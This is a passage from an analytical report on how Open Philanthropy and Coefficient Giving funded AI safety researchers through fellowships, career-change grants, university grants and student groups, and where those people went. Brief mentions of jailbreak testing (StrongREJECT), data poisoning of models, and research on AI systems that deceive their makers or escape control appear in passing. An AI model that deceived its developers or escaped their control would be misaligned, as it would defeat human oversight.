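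Four of the ten had done residencies, in which a company trains people in research for about a year. Adebayo told Google (2017) in an interview that he had been working at a start-up and saw the residency as the quickest way to reach the cutting edge of deep learning. He already knew some of the team's papers, and he talked to a few of its researchers during recruitment. He had therefore been through a hiring process at one of the leading labs two years before his fellowship.

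Experience like this helps someone get a job at a lab later, with or without an award. A former resident has colleagues who can recommend them, knows how the company hires and has shown that they can do the work. The company had also selected them before Open Philanthropy did. The award could still have affected which team they chose or what they worked on.

Six of the 12 fellows in the first table have worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or Google's other AI groups at some time: Maddison, Gauthier, Brown, Janner, Adebayo and Choi. Four of them had a link to a lab before the award, and only Brown and Janner joined one for the first time afterwards, as far as their biographies show. Matching fellows' names against the labs' past and present staff would count all six without separating these two groups.

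An earlier tie does not determine where someone ends up. None of the four fellows who had one is known to work at a frontier lab now, while the two at OpenAI mentioned none in their award biographies. The lack of a tie also doesn't show that the award made the difference. Brown already had Libratus and a best paper award at a leading conference to his name, so a lab would probably have noticed him without Open Philanthropy's help.

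Funding from a company is a weaker tie than working there. Raghunathan held a Google PhD fellowship and Liu held one from Microsoft, both alongside their Open Philanthropy fellowships. These awards aren't evidence that either student had worked at the company, but they do show that other funders were looking for the same people.

### Early and late classes

Nine of the 25 fellows in the first three classes (36%) had a known tie to an industrial lab, compared with one of the 16 in the last two (6%). The biographies that Open Philanthropy published in 2022 show that ties to academic safety research became more common over the same period.

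If more fellows from 2020 to 2022 joined lab safety teams than from 2018 and 2019, there are two obvious explanations. Open Philanthropy had started choosing students who already did this kind of research, and the labs had created many more posts by the time those students finished. The counts for the later classes are missing, so the size of any difference is unknown, but the early fellows offer a partial test of the second explanation.

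At least four of the early fellows left their PhD programs when lab safety teams were much larger than in 2018. Adebayo took his first job in 2022, Gauthier in 2023 and Ilyas in 2024, and Janner was still teaching as a graduate student in autumn 2022. None of them is known to have joined a lab safety team, although Janner joined a company that had one. The growth in jobs was not enough to draw these four in, which suggests that the interests students already have when they are chosen matter a good deal. But four people is a very small sample, and the early fellows who finished before 2022 may already have settled into other careers by the time the labs were hiring heavily.

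Both explanations are probably partly right, because a student who wants to work on alignment still needs a job offer. The best way to separate them would be to compare fellows from different classes who entered the job market in the same year. Adam Gleave, for instance, won a fellowship in 2022 but was already in the fifth year of his PhD, so he was probably looking for work at about the same time as Adebayo and Janner. Because fellows like these faced similar job markets, a consistent difference in where they went would more likely be due to how Open Philanthropy chose them, or what they did during their degrees, than to the growth of the labs.

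## Grants to individuals for study and career change

Open Philanthropy also paid for study outside the AI Fellowship, at first through a few separate awards and later through a programme with open applications.

### From two scholarships to a programme

Open Philanthropy set aside about $40,000 per year for each of the two AI students it supported in 2018, to cover tuition, fees, living expenses and travel. An AI Fellow received the same amount as a stipend alone. A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended about $547,800 over four years for Ethan Alley to do a PhD at MIT, roughly two and a half times the average cost of an AI Fellow. According to its *Global Catastrophic Risks Scholarships*, the aim was to support early-career researchers interested in global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and advanced AI.

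Open Philanthropy launched an early-career programme in 2020, mainly to pay for graduate study. The call for a later round, *Open Philanthropy's Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future*, also offered money for other "one-off career capital-building activities", meaning those that give people skills, experience or contacts for later jobs. Open Philanthropy then renamed the programme career development and transition funding, opened it to people later in their careers, and merged a separate biosecurity scholarship into it.

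| Awarded | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About $159,000 over two years | Two AI students |
| 2019 | About $547,800 over four years | One PhD student |
| February 2021 | About $1.77 million over two years | Early-career programme |
| February 2022 | About $4.83 million over two years | Early-career programme |
| 2022–2024 | $6,725,013 | Career development and transition programme |

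Open Philanthropy reported both the 2021 figure and the much larger February 2022 figure under the title *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. It did not say whether its total for 2022 to 2024 includes the February 2022 awards. If it does, only about $1.9 million remains for the rest of the three years. That would be a surprisingly sharp fall, so the total probably excludes at least some of those awards.

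The five amounts total $9.2 million if the last two overlap completely and $14.0 million if they don't overlap. Either way, Open Philanthropy spent more on these grants than on the five classes of the AI Fellowship. But some of the money went to people planning careers in biosecurity or policy, and Open Philanthropy didn't publish the share for AI or the number of recipients.

Coefficient Giving announced about $13.1 million in grants to 28 organisations that help people change career, chosen from 474 applications, in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026). This single round was nearly twice its three-year total for individuals, although it also covered many kinds of careers outside AI safety.

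### What the grants pay for

People in any country and at any career stage can apply at any time of year. Coefficient Giving will pay for degrees, unpaid internships, independent study, postdoctoral work, professional certificates, online courses, and time spent exploring a new career. Its examples of suitable applicants include a recent physics PhD who wants six months to learn machine learning and try interpretability projects, and a machine learning professor who wants a year's sabbatical to look into AI safety. Another is a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants six months to study and consider jobs in reducing AI risk, so the programme can also help people leave the industry.

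Applicants write a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, half the limit that Open Philanthropy set in an earlier version of the rules. They also submit a CV, a rough budget and any university transcripts. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks and sometimes interviews applicants or consults outside advisers. It has no fixed number of places and intends to fund every application that meets its general standard.

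In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would assess applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and makes its own grants to career changers. Coefficient Giving still makes the final decisions. Sharing applications should keep the two funders from paying the same person twice, or from each turning down a good applicant because it assumes the other will fund them.

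### Would they have found the money anyway?

Coefficient Giving wants to fund people who cannot otherwise find enough money, or whose funding comes with serious restrictions, such as heavy teaching duties or limits on what they can research. It warns that it may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support elsewhere.

Favouring applicants who lack other funding should raise the counterfactual effect of each grant. Suppose twenty equally promising people want to do a master's degree and a funder can pay for ten. Ten already have full scholarships and will study with or without a grant. Of the other ten, four could raise the money themselves and six could not. Giving the grants to the people with scholarships would produce no extra students, while giving them to the others would produce six.

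The rule also makes the grants' results harder to compare with the fellowship's. Turning away people with scholarships excludes some of the applicants whom universities and other donors rated most highly, so the recipients might have less impressive careers than the AI Fellows, on average, even if the money made more difference to them. Counting how many people from each programme reached a lab safety team would not show how much difference the money made.

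The rule has gaps, though. A person with no other funding may still change career without a grant by saving for a year, studying in the evenings or going straight into a job. Applicants also know their own prospects better than the funder does, and have little reason to look hard for other support before applying.

Coefficient Giving now asks recipients to report any other income during the grant, including wages and fellowships, and may change the grant's size or length accordingly. Open Philanthropy's earlier rules also favored people without other funding, but did not require this reporting. The change applies the same preference after the award, when recipients may have more income than they expected.

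### Four recipients

Coefficient Giving presents four past recipients on the programme's page. None of them joined a frontier lab.

| Recipient | Background | What the funding paid for | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandra Souly | Software engineer at Microsoft | A summer of study and a master's degree | UK AI Security Institute |
| Bryce Cai | Co-founder of a biology software start-up | Three to six months of career change | SecureBio |
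| Robi Rahman | Chemical engineering, then a master's in data science | Four months of part-time study and internships | Epoch AI, then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Cecil Abungu | Constitutional law | A year of research on AI governance, then a PhD | Doctoral research at Cambridge and work for a research programme in Africa |

Souly's current job is the closest to lab safety work. She decided to change careers after taking a BlueDot course, and the grant let her leave Microsoft and study machine learning at University College London without worrying about money. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where she co-wrote StrongREJECT, a test of how well people can trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, she has helped test frontier models before release and now looks for signs of misalignment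 in them. She has also worked with Anthropic on a paper about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data.

Open Philanthropy contributed to her career at two points, through her grant and through its funding of the Berkeley centre. But she wanted to work on AI safety before it funded her, and as a Microsoft engineer she might have saved enough for a master's degree. The grant probably got her there sooner and with less risk. It is much less clear whether she would have given up on the career change without it.

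Cai, the only one of the four to estimate how much difference the grant made, thinks his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without it. He had planned to spend the grant period on introductory projects in interpretability and other safety topics, but SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. There he built a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins, and the internship led to a full-time job.

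A delay of several months is a small loss over a 20-year career, but a much larger one if most of the important work has to happen in the next few years. By Cai's own estimate, he would still have joined the field without the grant, but later.

Rahman's grant looks even less decisive. He was already finishing a master's degree at Harvard, and the money supported part-time study and two short roles, one building software to identify endangered animals and the other helping with Stanford's 2023 report on AI trends. He then spent two years as a data scientist at Epoch AI, which studies those trends, before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. Both short roles were relevant experience for the Epoch AI job, but so was the degree.

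The strongest case may be Abungu's. His first grant, in early 2020, gave him a year to move from constitutional law to AI governance, with six months at each of two research organisations. Few other funders seem likely to have paid a constitutional lawyer to do this in 2020. The second, in late 2021, supported his PhD at Cambridge while he worked for ILINA, a programme that trains African researchers in AI governance and also receives money from Coefficient Giving. He says he would otherwise "probably have to do other kinds of work" to pay for the PhD, so the grant seems to have freed time he would have spent on that work.

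The funder chose these four from a group of unknown size, presumably because their careers went well, so their cases don't show how often a grant leads to a job in the field. Recipients might also flatter the funder, so it is somewhat reassuring that Cai and Abungu make such modest claims.

### A recipient at Anthropic

Adam Jermyn studied stars at the Flatiron Institute in New York from 2019 to 2022 and then became an independent researcher in AI interpretability and safety, according to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*. Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn Independent AI Alignment Research* lists a $19,231 grant for this kind of work. He is now a member of technical staff at Anthropic, according to *Adam Jermyn, PhD*, a profile by the Hertz Foundation, which had funded his graduate study.

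The profile does not list his team, but he probably works on interpretability or close to it. He gave feedback on the experiments and writing for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic interpretability paper, according to its acknowledgements.

Open Philanthropy paid Jermyn from its AI risk budget rather than through the career programme, though he closely resembles the physics PhD in the programme's list of examples. The sum is exactly ten weeks' pay at $100,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy may have calculated it that way. Ten weeks is long enough to finish a piece of research that an employer might notice. But Jermyn had already won Marshall and Goldwater scholarships and an international prize for his PhD, and with that record he would have had a good chance of getting into AI research without the grant.

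Other grants for independent research were much larger. Open Philanthropy gave Jérémy Scheurer $110,000 to work on alignment, as part of its strategy to increase the number of researchers focused on AI risk.

Some recipients of the career programme may well be on lab safety teams too. Open Philanthropy did not name the recipients covered by its 2022–2024 total, so finding them depends on recipients mentioning the grant themselves.

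### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, has also paid many people to learn about alignment or try working on it. Its grants for trying alignment research have often lasted about six months and paid around 70% of what the person could earn in industry, with more funding possible if the work goes well.

The Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023 (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2023*, 2023). The average grant was about $37,000, and the fund gave about four times as much per month as Open Philanthropy's career programme spent in 2022–2024. But the fund's total includes many grants for purposes other than study and career change, such as $200,000 to three people building a forecasting website and $316,000 to SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers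 with mentors.

*Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* describes how one recipient used his grant. After five months of study, he won a place at SERI MATS for two months of full-time research in Berkeley. He thought that discussing alignment with a study group had been a key part of learning about it, but said it was hard to tell because he couldn't see what would have happened without those discussions. The effect of the grant itself is hard to judge for the same reason.

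At least one outside review has examined the fund's results. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up the recipients of two early rounds of grants, at least two years after they received the money. Of the 23 grants assessed, worth $803,650, six had gone better than expected, five had gone about as well as expected, three had fallen short of what the fund hoped for, and three had failed. There was too little public information to judge the other six. So 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, or 65% of the 17 that could be judged.

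These figures are weak evidence about career-change grants, because only one of the grants was for learning new skills. The review was also meant to be quick, so Sempere searched only the web and two forums and contacted few recipients. Sempere left out five further grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Some recipients who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

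Sempere noticed that people with experience of the work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. This is consistent with a selection effect, and it's discouraging for career-change grants, whose recipients usually have little experience in their new field. Sempere suggested that people may try a direction unpaid, show that they can do it and get paid later. This favours people who can afford to start without pay.

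Members of the fund's team are more positive about the results. They launched a newer fund, the ARM Fund, in December 2023, and on its page *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* they write that many people they supported early on later made significant contributions to AI safety and governance. They may be right, but they were also asking for donations, and a list of successful recipients has the same weakness as Coefficient Giving's four cases.

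Sempere kept the assessments of individual grants private, apart from two examples, partly because a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. That is a good reason not to publish names, but a funder could still publish how many of its recipients were working in the field two or three years later.

### Are the grants too short?

Critics of short grants argue that changing career usually takes more than a year, so someone who quits a job for one year of funding may run out of money before finding a new job. They have advised applicants to Open Philanthropy to ask for two or three years of funding or find a backup funder. Some also worry that recipients who need more money will feel pressure to choose work that suits the funder's politics and reputation.

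Mathieu Putz, a member of Open Philanthropy's capacity building team, said in an online discussion that the grants are one-off by default and that most last less than a year, with PhDs the main exception. Recipients know this when they accept. He thought that most did not reapply and guessed that most found paid work within a year.

Putz's reply is convincing about whether recipients are misled, but less convincing about how much risk they take, because nobody has published figures to check his guess. Cai found a job quickly, but the funder chose him as an example. Abungu received a second grant, so the default does not rule out second grants. The critics accepted that short grants suit many people, but doubted that enough organisations had the money to hire researchers when the grants ended. If they are right, recipients who run short of money will tend to go to whichever employers are hiring,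 including AI companies.

Open Philanthropy had also tried longer grants. Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship* describes a two-year award, starting at $100,000 a year, for people early in their careers, with extra money for health insurance and new projects. Staff gave more weight to the applicant than to the applicant's plan, which they expected to change. Fellows who lost interest in the programme's goals could leave and keep three months' funding. Open Philanthropy closed applications in September 2023, after deciding that shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, made more sense in almost all cases.

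The career programme provides less financial security because it may reduce the grant if a recipient finds paid work early. This saves money for others but makes it harder for the recipient to build up savings before the next job ends. Short grants are therefore safest for people who already have savings or can return to a well-paid profession, as software engineers often can. A grant would make the most difference to people with neither, but they may be the least willing to give up a job for one.

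## Grants to universities, professors and student groups

A student whose salary comes from a professor's grant takes much less of this risk, because the professor has to keep finding the money. Open Philanthropy supported many students this way, by giving money to a university for one professor's group or a whole centre. The professors usually decided whom to take on.

### The main grants

The table covers grants for safety research at six institutions. It is incomplete because Open Philanthropy made other awards at some of them and sent some money through outside organisations.

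| Institution | Led by | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Stuart Russell (Center for Human-Compatible AI) | 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years |
| UC Berkeley | The same centre | 2019 | $200,000 over two years |
| UC Berkeley | The same centre | 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years |
| UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt | 2019 | $1,111,000 over three years |
| Stanford | Percy Liang | 2017 | $1,337,600 over four years |
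| Stanford | Percy Liang | 2021 | $1,500,000 over three years |
| Mila, Montreal | Yoshua Bengio, with two McGill professors | 2017 | $2,400,000 over four years |
| Mila, Montreal | The institute | 2024 | $2,000,000 over two years |
| MIT | Aleksander Madry | 2021 | $1,430,000 over three years |
| Cambridge | David Krueger | 2021 | $250,000 over four years |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | 2021 | $330,000 over three years |
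| Carnegie Mellon | Aditi Raghunathan | 2022 | $343,235 over three years |
| Carnegie Mellon | Virginia Smith and Steven Wu | 2025 | $584,108 over two years |

These 13 grants total about $29.0 million, more than three times the cost of the AI Fellowship. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) received 61% of the money. Its small 2019 grant was for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. The 2021 renewal roughly doubled CHAI's yearly support, from $1.1 million to $2.4 million.

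CHAI would probably not have opened when it did without the first grant. Russell did not plan to announce a centre unless he had substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon. He had applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7–10 million over ten years, but the competition was stiff and the decision was months away. He thought CHAI could eventually spend about $7 million a year, and $1.5–2 million in its first year, so the grant could cover more than half of the first year's budget.

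Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The forecast did not cover where CHAI's students would find jobs.

Training was an explicit aim of the Stanford grants. The first paid for Liang and three graduate students, at roughly $334,000 a year. Open Philanthropy planned a number of such grants to leading AI researchers, hoping to solve technical problems, establish the field and build a pipeline of younger researchers. It mentioned the pipeline again when it renewed Liang's funding. Open Philanthropy later gave Stanford $2,937,000 for Liang to develop a test of AI agents' cybersecurity abilities, more than the two earlier grants combined.

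In Montreal, two-thirds of the 2017 money went to Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues. The rest went to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University, according to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017). Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant supported the institute's safety research in general.

Several of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2021 and 2022 supported work on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. It funded Kolter and MIT's Madry, and gave Stanford $330,792 for Dimitris Tsipras, an early-career researcher. Many academics already studied robustness, and many other funders supported it, so some of this research would probably have gone ahead anyway.

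Open Philanthropy initially gave New York University only $40,000 over three years, for Samuel Bowman's project on a dataset for aligning language models. It sent the money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that hires staff and buys equipment for university groups.

### Open calls for proposals

Open Philanthropy gave professors much more money in April 2022, after inviting applications for alignment projects on deep learning systems. It awarded $14,459,002 in that round, half the total of all the grants in the table, according to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. The original list has 24 recipients, an average of about $600,000 each. Most were professors, including Bowman and He He at New York University, Roger Grosse at Toronto, Dan Klein at Berkeley and Chelsea Finn at Stanford.

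Open Philanthropy did not publish the individual amounts, and both the list and the total have changed since. David Krueger appears only in a later version, Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*.

The next large call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, closed in April 2025. It listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. New professors and people still looking for a faculty job could ask for money to start a lab.

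Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply for start-up money even if they might "go into industry instead", so it evidently knew that it was competing with companies for the same people. Such an offer could influence whether someone became a professor or joined a company, because they would know that there was money for their first students.

Partly because of the call, Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The 2025 total covered over 200 grants, but Coefficient Giving has not published the universities' share. One award from the call gave $584,108 to Smith and Wu at Carnegie Mellon, who study how to make a model lose dangerous knowledge permanently (Good Ventures, *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques*). In December 2025, Canadian professors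 Pascal Poupart at Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi at Carleton received $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025).

Universities may now be receiving a smaller share of a much larger budget. Coefficient Giving said in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it expected to commit over $1 billion that year to technical safety, security and field-building. The largest grants it mentioned were for independent organisations: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $68 million for Epoch AI. The Resolution grant alone is about eight times the total CHAI is known to have received from Open Philanthropy, including money sent through BERI.

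Speed may be part of the reason. Coefficient Giving now thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. A new PhD student needs about five years to finish, while an existing organisation can hire trained researchers at once. But many of the researchers these organisations hire trained at universities.

### How a grant can lead to a job

A professor with a grant can take on students and postdocs, host interns and buy computing time. The group publishes its research, often with a student as first author, and AI labs can then recruit people whose work they have read.

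Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, after professors and students said that more engineering support would help. In 2022 Open Philanthropy added $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to run it, and later gave $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and computing. These three grants bring CHAI's known total to about $19.6 million.

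Computing can matter as much as salaries. When Krueger was starting his group at Cambridge, it had fewer than two graphics processors per member, and none was state of the art, according to *David Krueger*, a grant record on the ARM Fund's website. He received $200,000 for computing in February 2021, probably from the Long-Term Future Fund, since the ARM Fund did not exist yet. Without good hardware, students would find it hard to run experiments on large models, experience that a frontier lab would value.

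It is hard to connect a particular grant with a particular result. For example, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* appeared at a leading conference in 2023. Its first author was Collin Burns, a 2021 AI Fellow, and his co-authors included Klein and Steinhardt (ML Anthology, *Steinhardt, Jacob*). Open Philanthropy had funded all three, through the fellowship, the 2022 call and the 2019 Berkeley grant. Any of these awards might have paid for some of the work, and Burns might have written the paper without any of them.

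The link is easier to see when the funder had particular students in mind. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 to Stanford for research by Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramer, largely because it considered Tramer a very strong student who was already doing excellent work on machine learning security. The money may have helped him do more of this work, but he did not need to change direction.

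A grant to Princeton is a better test of whether university money can bring people into alignment research. Open Philanthropy gave the university $500,000 over four years so that two students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, who worked on optimisation algorithms with Elad Hazan, could explore moving to alignment. The grant also covered teaching and course development. If neither student planned to switch before the grant and both work on alignment now, that would be fairly strong evidence that such funding can bring people into the field. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the outcome.

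### Where CHAI's researchers went

CHAI received the most money and had the most time to use it, so it is the natural group to follow. Seven of its earlier PhD students and postdocs took the following posts.

| Name | Position at CHAI | Post afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | PhD student | Research scientist, DeepMind |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | PhD student | Assistant professor, Princeton |
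| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | PhD student | Assistant professor, MIT |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | PhD student | Postdoc, Cornell Tech |
| Vael Gates | PhD student | Postdoc, Stanford |
| Karthika Mohan | Postdoc | Assistant professor, Oregon State |
| Adam Gleave | PhD student | Founder, FAR.AI |

Only Shah went to a frontier lab. Five of the others took university posts, and Gleave founded FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research. Most of the early AI Fellows also stayed in universities.

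Shah is also the clearest example of the path from a university grant to a lab. His advisers were Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, who all helped to lead CHAI. CHAI (2020) reported that his PhD research was on systems that pursue what their users intend rather than the literal objective they are given, and that he started the Alignment Newsletter while he was there. By the time he joined DeepMind, he had done alignment research and written about the field for others in it.

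But the grant probably did not bring Shah to Berkeley. CHAI opened in 2016, and Shah, Fisac and Hadfield-Menell were all finishing their PhDs in 2020, so they had very likely enrolled before the money arrived. CHAI could still have changed what they worked on, or given them more time and colleagues for work they already wanted to do.

The two 2021 graduates had less typical backgrounds. Gilbert's PhD was in machine ethics and epistemology, and Gates's was in neuroscience. Gates planned to use the Stanford post to study AI researchers, according to CHAI (2021). Neither was an obvious candidate for a technical safety team, so counting them as having failed to reach one would be misleading.

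These seven people are a small part of CHAI's alumni, and most of them left before the labs began to hire heavily. Students who arrived after the larger 2021 grant had many more lab jobs to apply for. A list of CHAI's own graduates also leaves out interns who trained there and went on to do PhDs elsewhere, such as Lauro Langosco at Cambridge and Cynthia Chen at ETH Zurich, both AI Fellows in 2022.

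Six former PhD students and postdocs from He He's group at New York University, who finished in 2023 or 2024, split evenly between companies and universities. Yanda Chen went to Anthropic, Trieu Trinh to Google DeepMind and Yuanzhe Pang to Meta. Shi Feng, Abulhair Saparov and Chen Zhao became assistant professors.

Two of those six are at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, compared with one of CHAI's seven. The numbers are too small to show that one group was better at placing people. Companies would have wanted He's students whether or not they had studied safety, because they worked on language, which became the labs' main business after 2022. Most of the six were also well into their training when her funding from the 2022 call arrived.

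### Students with more than one source of support

At least seven of the 21 AI Fellows in the 2020 and 2022 classes had an adviser or research centre that Open Philanthropy supported separately. They were Dan Hendrycks, Frances Ding, Cassidy Laidlaw, Langosco, Usman Anwar, Qian Huang and Gleave. The table shows who advised the first six, with two other advisers for comparison.

| Adviser | AI Fellows advised | Support for the adviser's research |
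|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Hendrycks, Ding (2020) | $1,111,000 in 2019 |
| Stuart Russell | Laidlaw (2022) | CHAI's grants from 2016 |
| Anca Dragan | Laidlaw (2022) | CHAI's grants from 2016; $775,000 for her own laboratory |
| David Krueger | Langosco, Anwar (2022) | $250,000 in 2021; a share of the 2022 call |
| Percy Liang | Huang (2022) | Grants in 2017 and 2021 |
| Moritz Hardt | Ding (2020) | None known |
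| Noah Goodman | Alex Tamkin (2020) | None known |

Open Philanthropy gave Steinhardt the 2019 grant to fund students working on robustness, value learning and related subjects. A few months later, two of his students won AI Fellowships. He could probably have paid both from his grant. If so, the fellowships made little difference to whether they could do safety research.

The fellowships may have helped students who never won one, though. The average award in the 2020 class was $230,000, so two fellowships could have let Steinhardt spend up to about $460,000 more on other students, and any effect would then show up in those students' careers.

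Anwar had even more sources of support. The Future of Life Institute shared the cost of his AI Fellowship, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. His adviser, Krueger, had Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant and money from the 2022 call. Open Philanthropy also gave Anwar £5,000 for research with Krueger. If he later joined a lab safety team, the people in charge of each award could list him as a success, so a total across the awards could count him several times.

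Open Philanthropy also continued to support people as their careers advanced. Raghunathan was an AI Fellow in 2018 and later received money for her own group at Carnegie Mellon, where Open Philanthropy had first supported her research in 2021. Ruth Fong, from the same class of fellows, and Hadfield-Menell, from CHAI, both received grants in the 2022 call. Gleave went from CHAI and the fellowship to founding FAR.AI, which now makes its own grants to academics and independent researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, Open Philanthropy provided $12 million for these grants, and experts must nominate the recipients.

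Funding the same people repeatedly makes sense if they are unusually good, and a funder learns a lot about a researcher from an earlier grant. It also means the recipients come from a fairly small network. Steinhardt, for example, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and also received its money (Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*). His research may well have deserved the grant, but he was helping the funder judge a field in which he and his students worked.

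Anyone measuring the effect of the money therefore cannot keep a separate list of successes for each type of funding. A fairer method would count each person once, add up everything the funder spent on them and their group, and estimate what they would have done without any of it.

### Professors who joined the labs

Some of the professors moved to frontier labs. Bowman joined Anthropic, where he has led safety research. In 2024 Dragan joined Google DeepMind, where her former student Shah already worked, to lead AI safety and alignment. Madry took leave from MIT in 2023 to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. Abbeel worked as a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016–2017 before returning to Berkeley, according to CHAI's *Our People*.

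Professors' moves to AI labs matter because each professor trains many people over a career. If a professor who normally takes on two PhD students a year stops for three years, six students have to find another supervisor, and in a subject with few senior academics some may choose a different topic. These moves therefore work against Open Philanthropy's original plan to build an academic field, even though lab safety teams gain experienced leaders.

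The loss is often partial. Bowman and He still led New York University's Alignment Research Group together in July 2026, when it received $25,000 from Microsoft (NYU (2026)). CHAI also still listed Dragan as faculty, but a listing doesn't show how much time a professor spends with students. Having a second leader, as the New York group does, probably helps a lot.

Students can also gain when their supervisor moves to a lab. The professor can tell them which problems matter there, recommend them to colleagues and hire them as interns. This may help existing students more than future ones, who might have nobody at the university to train them.

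The grants probably did not cause these departures. The professors were prominent before Open Philanthropy funded them, and the labs could offer far more money and computing power than a university. According to Coefficient Giving, some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies. A grant of a few hundred thousand dollars a year, most of it for students, would do little to match that.

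### Student groups

Open Philanthropy also supported university groups on AI safety and effective altruism, which reached students before they had a supervisor. These groups typically hold discussions and events to help members learn about these subjects.

Some grants were very small. Open Philanthropy gave Catherine Brewer £10,540 (about $11,600) for the OxAI Safety Hub, a new group in Oxford. Brewer later became a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving and helped recommend the $68 million for Epoch AI in 2026. Her career shows that a student group can lead to a job at the funder as well as at a lab.

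University groups apply for funding separately from professors seeking research grants. In its call for capacity building projects on AI, Open Philanthropy directed these groups to a different page. It said the capacity building programme was unlikely to fund an academic lab's general research, though it might fund training or mentoring that a lab hosted. Coefficient Giving still listed support for group organisers among its funding opportunities in 2026.

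MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, is probably the most successful project to come out of this student community. Students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative started it as a side project, and Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and accepts 4–7% of applicants.

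MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This share is much higher than in the early AI Fellowship classes, but MATS selects people who already want such a career, and it is reporting on its own alumni. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, cited MATS as an example of a small early grant that did very well, and disclosed that his wife had recently joined its staff. Most student projects never grow like this, and a fair estimate of the support's effect would have to include those that closed after a year.

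Student groups have also attracted criticism in the press. In July 2023 The Washington Post reported on the AI safety clubs at Stanford and other leading universities, and on their wealthy donors. Critics objected that the clubs drew talented students towards studying speculative disasters and away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. People in the field usually reply that the two concerns overlap, since learning to understand and control models better should help with both.

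That reply works well for research on interpretability and reliability, which is useful whatever harm one has in mind. It is weaker for research on AI systems that deceive their makers or escape their control, because a student who takes that up is choosing one set of problems over another. Whether this is a bad choice depends on how likely those dangers are, which the critics and the organisers disagree about.

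A student who is paid to run a group has a reason to present its cause favourably, and new members may not know who is paying. Outside organisations also fund campus organisers for religious and political causes, but a group should still tell its members where the money comes from.

Some members of the student groups would have found AI safety without them, especially after ChatGPT made AI a topic of everyday conversation, although critics and organisers both tend to assume that the groups change what students do. The groups probably have the most effect at universities where no professor works on safety, because interested students there have few other people to ask. At Berkeley or Stanford, a student could also have found the subject through a course, a supervisor or one of the research groups that Open Philanthropy was already funding.

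## How funded researchers were hired by lab safety teams

In 2018, when Open Philanthropy chose its first AI Fellows, a PhD in machine learning was probably the best preparation for a job on a lab safety team. Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's technical AI safety team, recommended the degree to anyone in a position to do one, because "this is where we are currently the most talent constrained" (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). DeepMind would also accept equivalent experience, and Leike spoke of hiring such people and then getting them to work on safety. Candidates had to be good at machine learning but did not necessarily need a record in safety.

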